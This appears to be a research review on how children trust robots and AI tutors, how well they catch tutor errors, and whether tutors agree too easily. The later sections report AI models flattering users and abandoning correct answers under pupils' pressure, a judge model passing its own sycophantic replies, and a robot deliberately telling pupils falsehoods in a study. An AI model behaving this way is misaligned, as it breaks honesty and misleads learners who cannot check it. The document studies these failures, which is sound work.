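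From about seven, children also distinguish between kinds of mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 287 children, aged six to nine, pictures of robots that differed only in colour. The children were told that one robot could understand and remember, another could feel happiness and love, and a third could feel hunger and pain. On factual questions, children trusted the robot that could think over the one with emotions, but they had no such preference in a social task. Differences in how children rated the robots emerged between seven and eight and grew with age. None of the robots had a record of right or wrong answers, so the descriptions alone changed which robot the children trusted. A school that introduces an AI tutor as very clever may similarly affect children's trust in it before it has answered any questions.

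Children do not always respond to human-like features in a machine as they do in a person. *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) found that young children infer what a person likes from where she looks, but not what a robot likes from where it looks.

### How trust falls with each mistake

Flanagan and colleagues measured trust round by round in an online guessing game. The players were 168 children aged four to seven and, separately, 168 adults, and each played with a video of either a Nao robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names, heard the partner's guess, and picked a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After every round, the game showed whether the player and the partner had been right, and an experimenter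 also told the children.

The table shows how many players picked the partner's name. Players who ignored the partner would pick it 33% of the time. Ranges cover different versions of the game, each with 28 players.

| Point in the game | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First round, knowing nothing about the partner | about 61% | about 81% |
| After one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two mistakes | 25–43%, but 7% with an openly unhelpful woman | 39–64% |
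| After three mistakes | 18–25%, but 11% with an openly unhelpful woman | 32–46% |

A group of children would score 61% if about two in five followed the stranger's advice and the rest guessed. Children's trust clearly rose after the partner had been right twice, and they still trusted the partner after one mistake. After a second mistake, they followed the partner no more often than if they had been guessing. Whether the partner was a robot or a woman made no overall difference at any stage.

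Older children followed the partner less than younger children, even while it was still right. Six- and seven-year-olds also lost more trust than adults once it began making mistakes, but four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults have learned from experience that people and machines are rarely right or wrong all the time.

Players who quickly lost trust in the partner were not necessarily judging it well. After two mistakes the partner had still been right four times out of six, and after three mistakes four times out of seven. Both rates are better than the one in three expected from guessing. Giving up on the partner makes sense if it has broken down or turned hostile, but a player who expected its average accuracy to continue should have kept following it.

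The partner's reaction to its own mistakes also affected whether children followed it. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added an apology, and others pointed at the player and gloated that they had given the wrong answer on purpose. After two mistakes, children were less likely to follow the gloating partners than the others. Only 2 of 28 children followed the gloating woman, which means they were avoiding her answer and not just ignoring it. Adults recognised the malice too, but they still followed the gloating partners about as much as the others.

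An apology helped the robot more than the woman. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following an apologetic robot were about three times the odds of following an apologetic woman. This estimate is very imprecise and comes from an unplanned analysis. The researchers suggest that older children hear a person's apology as politeness but take a robot's as sincere. The robot gave another wrong answer after apologising, so children reassured by its apology were worse off.

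When asked why the partner had started giving wrong answers, some children said it was broken or had tried to trick them. Others blamed themselves, for example for pressing the wrong button. A child who takes the blame for a machine's mistake is unlikely to report it.

After every round, the game showed all the children who was right, which is far more help than a pupil normally gets. In the fractions lesson, the tutor gave the wrong answer and also marked the girl's answer wrong. If the robot had done the marking in the guessing game, it could have marked all eight of its own guesses correct, and the children would have had no reason to stop following it.

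### Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots

As children get older, they become less inclined to think of machines as human. In the guessing-game study, younger children were more likely than older ones to say that the robot had feelings and could think for itself. But older children do not seem to think less of machines as sources of facts. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared a voice assistant with a person, and found that seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than four- and five-year-olds to take factual questions to the assistant and personal ones to the person. This is sensible, and a step towards calibrated trust.

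Some older children trust a machine even with questions about the future. In *Children's Judgments About Asking for Past, Present, and Future Information*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch asked 80 children aged seven to ten whether Google or a person could answer questions about past, present and future events, and which would answer better. The children favoured Google for all three. They thought questions about the future were the hardest for either to answer, yet chose Google most often for these. This choice can be reasonable, since Google can find a weather forecast or a fixture list, but it suggests that children may fall back on Google when they doubt that anyone knows the answer. *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions* (2025) is a later, larger comparison by the same researchers, with 164 children of the same ages.

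There is less evidence about chatbots. For *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research presentation, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. While 98% chose a doctor over a chatbot, only 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. The children recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but thought that it could not have experiences of its own or empathise. These objections matter less for schoolwork than for health, so children may prefer chatbots more strongly for schoolwork, but Murugavel and Girouard did not ask about it.

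### Are six- and seven-year-olds sceptical of machines?

The guessing game seems to show that children become more sceptical of machines as they start school, while the Google studies seem to show that they prefer machines to people. Another game also suggests greater trust in machines. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine guess which of two boxes hid a doll, after a human or a Nao robot in the same room had guessed. Overall, children trusted the two partners about equally, but three-year-olds tended to trust the human more and seven-year-olds the robot. The evidence for a change with age is weak, because only about a dozen children of each age played with each partner.

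Differences in what the studies measured explain most of the conflict. The older children in the guessing game were warier of the woman as well as the robot, so their caution was mainly about unfamiliar partners. They knew nothing about how good their partner was, whereas most children have already seen Google answer questions. Even in the guessing game, children who thought the robot knew a lot trusted it more. Schoolchildren probably want a reason to trust a source and find one in Google's reputation.

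The studies also involved different judgments. Children in the Google studies judged whether Google or a person was likely to know more, without seeing either make a mistake, while those in the guessing game decided whether to follow a partner that had just been wrong. The children's ages barely overlapped, since those in the guessing game were six on average and those in the Google studies were seven to ten. A better test would give the same children a familiar and an unfamiliar machine and have both make the same mistakes. If reputation explains the results, children should trust the familiar machine more at first, and perhaps for longer after it starts making mistakes.

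Scepticism may not keep growing with age, given the adults' results. If people become more forgiving of mistakes between age seven and adulthood, the change could happen during the teenage years, when use of AI for schoolwork is highest. Nobody between 8 and 17 played the guessing game, so it cannot show when any change happens.

### What changes when the machine is a language model

The most useful result for AI tutors is that five-year-olds can judge a machine by how accurate it has been, even when they know it is a machine. To do this, they have to notice its mistakes, which is much harder when the mistakes are plausible, as a language model's usually are.

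A good tutor's mistakes are also far apart. In the guessing game, trust collapsed after two mistakes in a row. If a tutor gets 2% of its answers wrong at random, a pupil will see an average of about 2,550 answers before two wrong ones occur in a row, which would take over four months at 20 answers a day. If she notices only half of the mistakes, she will see about 10,100 answers on average before noticing two in a row. Real mistakes cluster in difficult topics, so this may happen sooner. But the experiment does not show how children respond to two mistakes that are weeks apart, with hundreds of right answers in between.

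The robot experiments used made-up names, which may make children look more dependent than they need to be, because no child can work out whether an object is a "lorp" or a "blap". The experiments provide little evidence about what children do when they can test an answer themselves, as they can with some schoolwork. Some pupils may catch mistakes that a tutor's past accuracy would not have led them to expect.

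The guessing game also lasted only about ten minutes. A pupil may use the same tutor for a whole school year, and after months of good answers she may forgive mistakes that would have made her distrust a stranger. She may also learn where it tends to fail. Flanagan and colleagues say it is unclear how more experience with the robot would change the results.

Finally, a scripted robot gives the same answer even if a child objects, but a language model can defend a mistake with reasons tailored to her, or apologise and abandon a correct answer. The partners in the guessing game did neither. They admitted every mistake, including the ones they claimed to have made on purpose, so the children never had to decide whether to believe a machine that insisted it was right.

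## Can children tell when an AI tutor is wrong?

Children can often tell that an AI tutor is wrong if they have already worked out the answer themselves. Otherwise, primary-school pupils judge its sums only slightly better than chance. In one experiment, pupils aged 14 and 15 could not tell a chatbot's vague explanations from its good ones. Adults new to a subject also miss most of a chatbot's mistakes. Only a handful of studies have tested this, and several used language models that are now old.

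### A robot that got half its sums wrong

Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, in *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, tested 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5, aged roughly 7 to 11, at an English primary school in 2023. A humanoid robot called Pepper answered questions from the Year 3 maths curriculum, using answers from the language model gpt-3.5-turbo. Each group saw 20 questions, and the robot's answer or explanation was faulty on ten.

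For each question, the pupils first wrote down their own answer. The robot then gave its answer aloud and on a screen, and the pupils rated it by choosing one of five faces. If the answer was faulty, the robot apologised and gave the right one. These pupils, like the children in the robot guessing game, therefore had feedback that a tutor's pupils normally lack.

The pupils flagged 72% of the wrong answers. Helal and colleagues also found that pupils did better when they had solved the problem themselves. We calculated the table from the counts on their charts to show how much better, treating a rating of "undecided" as not flagging the answer.

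| | Wrong answers flagged (hit rate) | Right answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who had solved the problem | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) | 2.6 |
| Pupils who had not | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) | 0.5 |

*Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone tells wrong answers from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

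The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the pupils who had solved the problem, d′ is 0.88 − (−1.74), or 2.6. For those who had not, it is 0.36 − (−0.16), or 0.5. A child who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0, no matter how often she objects.

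The d′ measure separates a child's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones from her willingness to object. A bold pupil who flags 84% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones has a d′ of 1, as does a timid pupil who flags 50% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones.

A pupil who just compares the robot's answer with their own written one can find its mistakes if their own answer is right, but will object to every right answer if their own is wrong. Pupils with a wrong answer objected to 44% of the robot's right answers but accepted 41%. Those who accepted them may have recognised the right answer when they saw it, or assumed that the robot knew better.

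These figures are less precise than they look. Each pupil rated about 20 answers, and ratings from one child are not independent, so a few children who guessed throughout could have produced many of the false alarms. Helal and colleagues' significance tests have the same weakness. The problems that pupils solved were presumably the easier ones, so the robot's mistakes on them may have been more obvious. Up to 20 pupils sat together and may have influenced one another. The treatment of undecided ratings matters less, since counting them as flags gives d′ values of 2.7 and 0.7.

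Pupils who had solved a problem still often missed a faulty explanation of it. About a fifth of the ratings were of answers that the researchers classed as partly correct, which seem to have been mostly right answers with faulty explanations. Pupils who had solved the problem gave 177 of these ratings. They called the answer correct in 109 and flagged it in only 32. They probably checked only whether the robot's answer matched theirs, which was reasonable because the questionnaire asked about the robot's answer. But pupils learn methods from a tutor's explanations, and a faulty method may give them a wrong answer on the next problem.

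### How often tutors are wrong now

Current models very rarely get a Year 3 sum wrong, but tutoring also involves harder tasks. Recent measurements of AI tutors' error rates range from about one message in 700 to one in six.

The lowest figure comes from a maths trial with British pupils aged 13 to 15. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. The model had a lot of help, because it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Human tutors also read every draft before the pupil did. They counted errors when they later reviewed the drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any mistake that a tutor approved without noticing.

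Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* also reports that the Khanmigo tutor is more accurate when it has human-written exercises, hints and solutions. Khan Academy uses a separate system to check the tutor's calculations.

But a model can have the right answers and still explain them badly. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), researchers gave a model the correct answers to a statistics mock exam and had it write feedback for 70 students. They found errors in 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback. They counted even single wrong words and poor translations as errors, but some of the feedback misexplained statistical concepts.

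Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, studied chatbots that teachers in higher education had set up themselves, mostly on Claude and GPT models. They found incorrect content in 10.1% of 900 conversations with the chatbots' intended users, all adults. A typical conversation had seven messages, about half of them from the chatbot, so if mistakes fell at random, about 3% of replies would contain one (our calculation).

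The highest figure comes from *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), which recorded 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 in a classroom as they learned Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks. The tutor, a Gemini voice model, could hear the pupils and see their screens. Of its 1,170 replies about the task, 17% contained a central factual error and another 19% were imprecise or misleading. The paper cites an earlier voice tutor for 14- and 15-year-olds that did worse, giving wrong feedback 28.6% of the time. The recordings date from December 2025, and newer voice models probably make fewer mistakes.

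A tutor's error rate depends heavily on how much information it has about the task and how accurately it detects what the pupil is doing. A text tutor with an answer key may be wrong once in hundreds of messages, while a voice tutor interpreting a screen and a noisy classroom may be wrong several times in a lesson.

### When mistakes are rare

Half of the robot's answers were faulty, but most tutors are right far more often, which makes false alarms matter more.

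Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers and 20 of them are wrong. At the rates in the robot experiment, pupils who had not solved the problems would flag 13 of the wrong answers and 427 of the right ones, so about 3% of their flags would be correct. Pupils who had solved the problems would flag 16 wrong answers and 40 right ones, so about 29% of their flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

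| Share of the tutor's answers that are wrong | Correct flags, pupils who had solved the problem | Correct flags, pupils who had not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 17% | 80% | 23% |
| 2% | 29% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |

An adult would be wise to check every objection from a pupil who had solved the problem when the tutor is as unreliable as the one in the Scratch lessons. But if a pupil who had not solved the problem objects to a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that the tutor has made a mistake rises only from 2% to 3%.

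Real children would probably not keep flagging at the same rates. The pupils in the robot experiment soon learned that the robot was often wrong, which gave them reason to be suspicious. A child whose tutor is nearly always right has less reason for suspicion, so she would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more of the real mistakes.

She might instead judge the tutor by its record, as five-year-olds do with robots. But a short record without mistakes is weak evidence that the tutor is reliable. A tutor that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 checks (0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the pupil notices every mistake. If she notices 81% of them, as the pupils who had solved the problems did, the chance that she sees no mistakes in 20 answers rises to 44%.

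The answers a child can check are also a poor sample of the tutor's answers, because they are mostly easy ones, on which the tutor is likely to be most accurate. A pupil who has confirmed 59 of its spellings, for example, has learned very little about how well it explains osmosis.

### Mistakes with nothing to compare

Some of a tutor's worst faults involve no false statement. In the Scratch lessons, the tutor overlooked the pupil's mistake in 371 of the 603 replies where there was one to address (61.5%), though several replies could concern the same unsolved problem. A pupil who knows the truth can catch a false statement, but to notice that the tutor has overlooked her mistake, she has to know that she made one.

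Scratch gives pupils some help in spotting a tutor's mistakes, because they can run the program and see whether the cat walks in a square. One child complained to someone nearby that whenever they told the tutor the program was not running properly, it replied that this was great.

This tutor did much better when an adult tested it than when pupils used it. Before the lessons, one of the researchers tried it in a quiet room, describing a pupil's mistakes clearly and one at a time, and it missed only 16% of them. In the lessons, the pupils gave short answers, interrupted it and talked to their neighbours. Jacobs and colleagues cannot say which of these behaviours caused the tutor's errors, or whether it misread the screen.

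Few of the pupils noticed the tutor's errors. They had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong, but 9 of the 23 agreed that they trusted its answers to always be correct. Only 7 agreed that it sometimes made mistakes or talked nonsense, although it had overlooked mistakes in 22 of the 23 sessions and invented some in the other.

The pupils seldom corrected the tutor either. Of the 1,216 things they said to it about their work, 54 were corrections, and some of those were about its pace or tone. Even if each correction had addressed a different one of the 199 central errors, the pupils would have challenged only 27% of them. Their most common remark was "yes". Jacobs and colleagues point out that young children often say they have understood when they have not, so a voice tutor may move on when a confused child says "yes".

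A vague explanation also gives a pupil nothing to contradict. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) had 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 investigate science problems with ChatGPT 3.5 and rate how useful each answer was. The researchers sorted the answers into high-level ones, which explained how something worked, and low-level ones, which were vague or circular or gave an isolated fact. Pupils accepted 75.9% of the high-level answers and 71.4% of the low-level ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was 0.07, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

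The scoring may understate how well the pupils judged the answers. They could rate an answer 1 (no use), 2 (general or incomplete) or 3 (what they needed). The researchers counted both 2 and 3 as acceptance, even though 2 was quite an accurate rating for a vague answer.

Even when pupils rightly found an answer unsatisfactory, they asked a follow-up question only 31.8% of the time. Only 22 of the whole group's roughly 400 questions to ChatGPT were follow-ups. Pupils who followed up on low-level answers tended to solve more of the problems, as did those who were better at judging answers.

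### Why fluent steps mislead

Most adults who give a clear, orderly explanation know what they are talking about, because it is hard to produce one otherwise. Children who have learned from people to trust such explanations will also trust them from a chatbot. This works badly, because a language model can write numbered steps just as easily when they are wrong. In the Scratch lessons, only 25 of the tutor's 1,170 replies sounded at all stiff or artificial, so at least 174 of the 199 replies with a central factual error sounded natural. The pupils liked this tone, and more of them agreed that the tutor was friendly and patient than agreed with any other statement about it.

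In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong. The girls marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, and were asked why they believed what they read. They marked the wrong answers correct 59% of the time. The figure was highest, at 73%, for instructions on adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. Some girls said they believed these instructions partly because they were set out in four numbered steps. Others trusted a list of research papers because it had dates and the titles seemed to fit.

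In one of its wrong answers, ChatGPT gave 32,874 × 34,918 as 1,147,010 and showed its working. The right answer is 1,147,894,332, about a thousand times as large. A rough estimate would have exposed the mistake, since 30,000 × 30,000 is 900 million. But about half of the girls accepted the answer. One said that ChatGPT had gone through the normal process of multiplication, and another said that calculators had been able to do such calculations for years.

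The same working also helped some girls catch the mistake. In one of the two workshops, a few thought it looked odd and redid the sum, and others saw this and joined in. Only 36% of that group marked the wrong answer as correct, compared with 67% in the other workshop, where very few tried the sum. Steps help a pupil who checks them, because each is a smaller claim than the final answer, but they make a wrong answer more convincing to a pupil who only sees that they are there. A chatbot's written steps also may not show how it reached its answer.

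Solyst and colleagues focus on the wrong answers, so their study does not show how often the girls doubted right ones. The girls also saw only screenshots, so they could not question the chatbot. After learning that it could get a multiplication wrong, some began to ask whether anyone should trust it on medical questions, which is sensible as long as it does not turn into suspicion of everything.

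Pupils who have no way of checking what they are told may believe absurd things. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, had a robot head give short talks to 22 Japanese pupils aged 14 and 15. The researchers wrote the talks and made eight of the ten deceptive. In one, the robot said that Suriname, a tropical country in South America, is known for its cold weather and that its people eat penguins for dinner. In most of their answers, the pupils said that the robot was telling the truth, and every pupil was surprised when the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Pupils were more likely to believe the robot completely when it had a realistic human face than when it had a cartoon one. The study was small and took place at school, where pupils have good reason to expect lessons to be true.

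### Adults who could look it up

A pupil with a textbook beside her can in principle check much of what a tutor tells her. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners do this, though the 177 participants were college students and other adults. The participants studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make particular mistakes. They had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, and could earn a small bonus for using the button to report them.

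Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) found that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's mistake. Some may have noticed mistakes without reporting them, but many clearly believed what they read. Learners whose chatbot made mistakes got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

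Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already believed. This saves time for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has few beliefs that a wrong answer could contradict, and some of those may be wrong too. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants reported mistakes more often if they trusted the chatbot less, and less often if they had less experience with chatbots or were not native English speakers.

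No comparable experiment has given children a textbook and a bonus, but children would face the same difficulty because they also need a reason to consult the textbook.

### Does it get easier with age?

*Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* (Bakhtiari and Girouard) describes an unfinished University of Michigan study of children aged 7 to 14, with 149 of 288 planned responses collected at the time of the report. Each child reads two statements, from two adults, two doctors or two chatbots, and picks the one with an error. So far, younger children have found the error less often.

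However, the errors are grammatical, so older children may do better just because they read better. The children also know that one of the two statements contains an error, while a pupil using a tutor doesn't know whether there is one. Murugavel and Girouard described an earlier plan that included typing mistakes, made-up answers and faulty logic. Results on the last two would be more relevant to tutoring.

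Older pupils did no better in the robot experiment. By our count, pupils in Years 3, 4 and 5 flagged 72%, 73% and 72% of the wrong answers, although all of them had Year 3 questions, which should have favoured the older ones. Helal and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty may have distracted the older pupils, or that they were following a different curriculum. Boys and girls also flagged wrong answers about equally often, but boys flagged 22% of the right answers and girls flagged 10%, probably because the girls solved more of the problems.

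A child's ability to spot a tutor's mistake seems to depend more on what she knows about the question than on her age. Children know more each year, but their schoolwork also gets harder. A 15-year-old would spot a mistake in a Year 3 sum at once, but her tutor is teaching her chemistry, in which she is a beginner.

### When the child knows more than the machine

Even young children can catch an AI's mistakes when they can check its answers themselves. The University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes 21 children aged 6 to 11 who played a game of visual puzzles and watched AI models try to solve them. The children could see whether a solution was right, and they spotted mistakes in both the solutions and the models' written explanations. The university does not report what share of the mistakes they caught.

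A hobby can have the same effect. For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions. This meant finding results that were wrong, that they disagreed with or that might hurt someone. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their experience as members of particular social groups, and trends that adults might not know about.

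A teenager who plays the cello, for instance, would immediately see that a generated picture of one has too many strings. Her knowledge comes from the instrument, so a convincing picture does not sway her. She is also likely to look closely, because she cares about cellos, and to feel entitled to object. A hobby can therefore supply the ground truth, the attention and the will to act that an overseer needs. In the workshop, some of that will came from the researchers, who had asked the teenagers to look for faults. In addition, 15 of the 17 teenagers already had some experience of computing.

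The French pupils who said they were more confident in their knowledge of a science topic were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers about it, as were those with more positive attitudes to AI. Knowledge helped a great deal in the robot experiment, but there Helal and colleagues looked at whether pupils had actually solved the problem, whereas Abdelghani and colleagues asked the French pupils how confident they felt. A pupil who overestimates her knowledge may see no need to examine an answer that sounds familiar.

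Children's hobbies also rarely match the lesson. A girl who knows a lot about horses can catch a tutor's mistakes about horses, but that knowledge does not help her check its explanation of photosynthesis.

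## Can children tell when an AI tutor agrees with them too easily?

Children probably can't tell in most cases, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. The pupils who caught the maths robot's mistakes seem to have done so mainly by noticing that its answers differed from their own. When a tutor agrees with a pupil's wrong answer, there is no difference to notice. Even four-year-olds can discount praise from a teacher who praises everything, but only if they can see how good the work is, and pupils who need a tutor often can't judge that.

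### How training on approval leads to agreement

To adjust a language model after its initial training, the developer has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of these scores, or *reward signals*, reflect whether an answer is correct, and others reflect whether people like it. People tend to favour answers that agree with them. The models that developers train to predict people's ratings also tend to give such answers higher scores, according to research by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* A developer can therefore produce a sycophantic model without meaning to.

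The weight the developer gives each signal matters. Suppose a pupil insists on a wrong answer, and the developer scores three possible replies for accuracy and for how much pupils like them. The scores here are invented.

| Tutor's reply | Accuracy | Approval | Total if approval counts for 40% | Total if approval counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects her plainly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
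| Says she has a point, then hints at the right answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Agrees with her | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

When approval gets more than half the weight, the blurred correction scores higher than the plain one. Flat agreement never scores highest. With scores like these, putting too much weight on approval produces a tutor that blurs its corrections, which a child will find harder to spot than a tutor that wrongly says 1/3 is larger than 3/8.

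In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

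OpenAI's automated tests before launch looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

Like a tutor's pupil, the users in that trial judged the model by their impression of its replies, and they liked the replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A pupil's rating is also short-term feedback, because she gives it seconds after reading the reply, before a test could show whether she learned anything.

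### How often models give way to a pupil

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The study used simulated students rather than real pupils, and varied what the student seemed to believe. In the plain version, the student only asked for the right answer. In the others, the student also suggested an answer ("Is it C?") or named two options they were deciding between.

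The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% of the plain questions right. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15, to about 53%, when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The tutor was therefore least accurate when students had the wrong idea and most needed its help.

Larger models were less swayed by what the student suggested. GPT-4.1-nano was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the student suggested a right answer than when they suggested a wrong one, while the gap for GPT-4o was 8 points. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned 6.2% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes gives its smaller models to people without a subscription, who presumably include many children.

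An adviser can reasonably take a hint from someone who knows the subject, but a pupil asking for the answer is a poor source of hints. GPT-4.1-nano also shifted its probabilities much further than any hint could justify. On one question it gave the right answer, B, a probability of 64%, but when the student asked whether the answer was C, it gave C 99%. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the question first. Models that reason first may be harder to sway.

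Unlike Arvin's students, who only made suggestions, the simulated pupils in EduFrameTrap argue with the tutor. Kasneci and Kasneci built this benchmark from 360 misconceptions. A pupil states a misconception, the tutor replies, the pupil presses for agreement, and the researchers score the tutor's second reply. Some pupils use advanced jargon that does not belong in the lesson, such as terms from relativity in a question about everyday motion. Others say that their notes or teacher agree with them, or ask the tutor not to tell them they are wrong.

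The researchers used 108 of the misconceptions to refine their scoring and the other 252 to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of its replies, but the two were susceptible to different kinds of pressure.

| How the pupil presses | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses out-of-place jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
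| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave way more often than these averages in some subjects. GPT-5.2 gave way to 29% of pupils who asked for reassurance in economics, and Claude to 30% of those who used jargon in chemistry. GPT-5.2 gave way about as often to hesitant pupils as to assertive ones, and Claude gave way to jargon most often (27%) when the pupil sounded unsure.

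The scoring shows how hard this kind of sycophancy is to recognise. Kasneci and Kasneci had the same two models judge all the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic and 5.3% of Claude's, while Claude flagged about 14% of each. The models disagreed about 530 of the 4,529 replies. The researchers read all 530 and judged 520 to be sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the models had agreed and found 10 sycophantic ones that both had missed.

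If both judges missed sycophancy at that rate throughout, the true share of sycophantic replies would be about 23% rather than 14%, though the sample is small and anything from about 19% to 30% is plausible. However, the researchers made the final decisions themselves, and their standard may have been strict because they were arguing that sycophancy is a safety risk. By that standard, GPT-5.2 passed about four in five of the sycophantic replies, even though it had the whole conversation and a scoring guide. A child who holds the misconception has no guide and no reason to look for a fault.

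*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, tested eleven models on simulated school mathematics, using both real and made-up examples of pupils' reasoning. As in Arvin's study, the models were more accurate when the student first suggested a right answer and less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Once a model had answered correctly, an appeal to authority was especially likely to make it switch to the student's wrong answer. Arguments about the mathematics did the least harm, which is mildly encouraging because teachers want pupils to argue their case.

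In the thesis, models also assessed a student's reasoning. They were most easily misled when the student doubted reasoning that was correct, and they then diagnosed misconceptions the student did not have. If the girl in the fractions lesson had written, "I put 3/8 but I've probably got it wrong," a tutor that agreed too readily would have agreed that she was wrong. A sycophantic tutor may therefore lead an under-confident pupil to give up right answers, and she is unlikely to suspect flattery when it has just told her she is wrong.

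A model can adopt a user's mistakes even when the user doesn't press it to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people do survival ranking tasks, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose first rankings were worse got worse advice, and their final rankings suffered. Training participants to write prompts that discourage sycophancy made the assistant copy their mistakes less, but it did not solve the problem.

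### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Both companies have since replaced the models in EduFrameTrap. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* in March 2026, about three months after the version of GPT-5.2 that Kasneci and Kasneci tested. In June, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, which was already newer than the model in the benchmark. It also cautioned about "wet blanket" responses, which sound like the opposite fault.

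*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared how much older and newer models flattered and agreed with users, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. None of these results comes from tutoring. The current figure for tutors under pressure could be well below 14%, but it is probably higher for the small, cheap models that some products use.

### What praise tells a young child

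A tutor can also be sycophantic by praising poor work, and there is direct evidence about how children judge such praise, though the teachers studied were human. *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018) tested 40 four- and five-year-olds. Each child traced two shapes, and an experimenter put each tracing in an envelope so the child could no longer see it. The child then watched two videos in which a boy called Johnny showed a teacher six tracings, three that followed the lines well and three that did not. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it only about the good ones and called the rest "okay", in an equally friendly tone.

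The experimenter then took the child's envelopes out of the room and brought them back with a sticker on each. She said that one teacher had called the first tracing great and the other had called the second one great. When she asked which tracing was best, 29 of the 40 children (72.5%) picked the one that the selective teacher had praised. We would expect this score if 45% of the children used what they had seen of the teachers and the rest guessed.

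Adults did better at a similar task. When 86 adults chose between another child's hidden tracings, 87% picked the one that the selective teacher had praised. When the researchers asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of the adults named the one who praised everything, but the children split almost evenly. The children may have misunderstood this question. If they understood it, many of them discounted that teacher's praise without realising that she might have been trying to be nice.

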